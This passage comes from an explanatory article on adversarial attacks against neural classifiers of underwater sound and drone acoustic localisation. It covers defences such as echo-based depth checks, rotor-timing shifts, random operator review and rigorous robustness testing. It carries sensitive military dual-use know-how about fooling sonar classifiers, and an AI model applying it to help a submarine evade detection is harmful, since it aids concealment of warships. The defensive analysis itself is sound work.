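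Other checks use the ship's own noise, which a weak perturbation leaves mostly intact. The surface echo described earlier creates gaps in the spectrum whose spacing depends on the source's depth. With a hydrophone 50 metres deep and a source one kilometre away, the gaps are about 300 Hz apart for a source 50 metres deep and 3,000 Hz apart for one 5 metres deep. If the classifier labels the source a cargo ship but the gaps suggest a depth of 50 metres, the label is probably wrong. The defender needs a reasonable estimate of the source's distance to use this check, and waves or extra echoes can blur the pattern.

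The contact's movement should also fit its label. A contact labelled a tug but moving at 25 knots should be rechecked. Radar, cameras and AIS can help confirm that there is a surface ship where the sound comes from. If they show no ship there, the source may be submerged. But if a submarine is mislabelled as a cargo ship and a real cargo ship is nearby, these sensors could seem to confirm the false label.

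### The drone's defence

The drone that Shor and colleagues attacked can also defend itself by changing its own sound. Its computer shifts the timing of all the rotors by a known amount. This delays the drone's noise but leaves the attacker's sound unchanged. If $r(t;j)$ is the signal at a microphone when the rotors are delayed by $j$ time steps and $v(t)$ is the attacker's sound at that microphone, then

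$$r(j;j)-r(0;0)=v(j)-v(0)$$

Suppose the drone's noise at time zero is 3 and the attacker's sound is 0.5, so the microphone receives 3.5. The drone then delays its noise by one step. At time one, the microphone receives the same 3 from the drone and −0.2 from the attacker, or 2.8 in total. The difference of −0.7 is the change in the attacker's sound. Repeating this for every step reveals the attacker's sound except for a constant, which the team set to zero. The drone then subtracts that sound and estimates its position again.

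In the simulation, the defence reduced the average position error from 37% to below 6%, close to the level without an attack. But it takes several seconds to recover one perturbation, and it works only if the attacker's sound repeats exactly and the source stays still. The experiment doesn't include an attacker who responds to the rotor changes. Shor and colleagues argue that sound travels too slowly for an attacker to respond instantly, but an attacker could vary the sound unpredictably without waiting for the drone.

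An active sonar could change its pulse unpredictably from one ping to the next. Real echoes would match each new pulse, but a prerecorded perturbation wouldn't. A repeater that copies each new pulse would still evade this defence. A passive sonar can't use this method on a ship because it doesn't control the ship's noise.

### The human operator

Faria and Souza Filho describe automatic classifiers as an aid that reduces the sonar operator's workload and makes decisions more reliable. An operator may still recognise a contact despite a weak perturbation, as the previous section explained, but only if the software doesn't discard the contact first.

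One remedy is to have operators review a random sample of the contacts that the network discards. If they review 5%, a submarine that the network discards on 12 separate occasions has a 46% chance of being reviewed at least once. The sample has to be random because an attacker who can make the network label a submarine as background can probably also make it confident in that label. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would then miss the attack. Operators should classify each contact before they see the network's answer, so that it doesn't influence them.

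### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would compare an ordinary network with a defended one of the same design, train both on the same recordings, and test both on ships that were not in those recordings. The researchers would report each network's accuracy without an attack, with random noise, and with computed perturbations as strong as that noise. They would also increase the perturbation until the defended network failed, and look for a fault in the attack if it never did.

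The attacker should know everything about the defence, including any filters, temperatures and consistency checks, and be able to compute gradients through all of it. If the defence includes random choices, the attacker should average over them. A separate team should design the attacks and have a strong incentive to succeed. For a navy that can't publish its network, that team could be another government laboratory with access to the weights.

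To show that a defence would work at sea, researchers should test it against sound that a real source can emit. They should pass that sound through channels that weren't used to train the defence, and place the emitter both on the ship and well away from it. They should report how often the attacker gets the label they want for a whole passage, and how often the defence raises an alarm when there is no attack.

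The number of ships matters more than the number of segments. An attack that worked on 5% of ships would still have about a 5% chance of failing on all 59 ships in a test, so it takes at least 59 independent ships without a successful attack to be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 5%. With the 28 ships in the Brazilian study, a success rate of 10% would remain plausible even if no attack succeeded.
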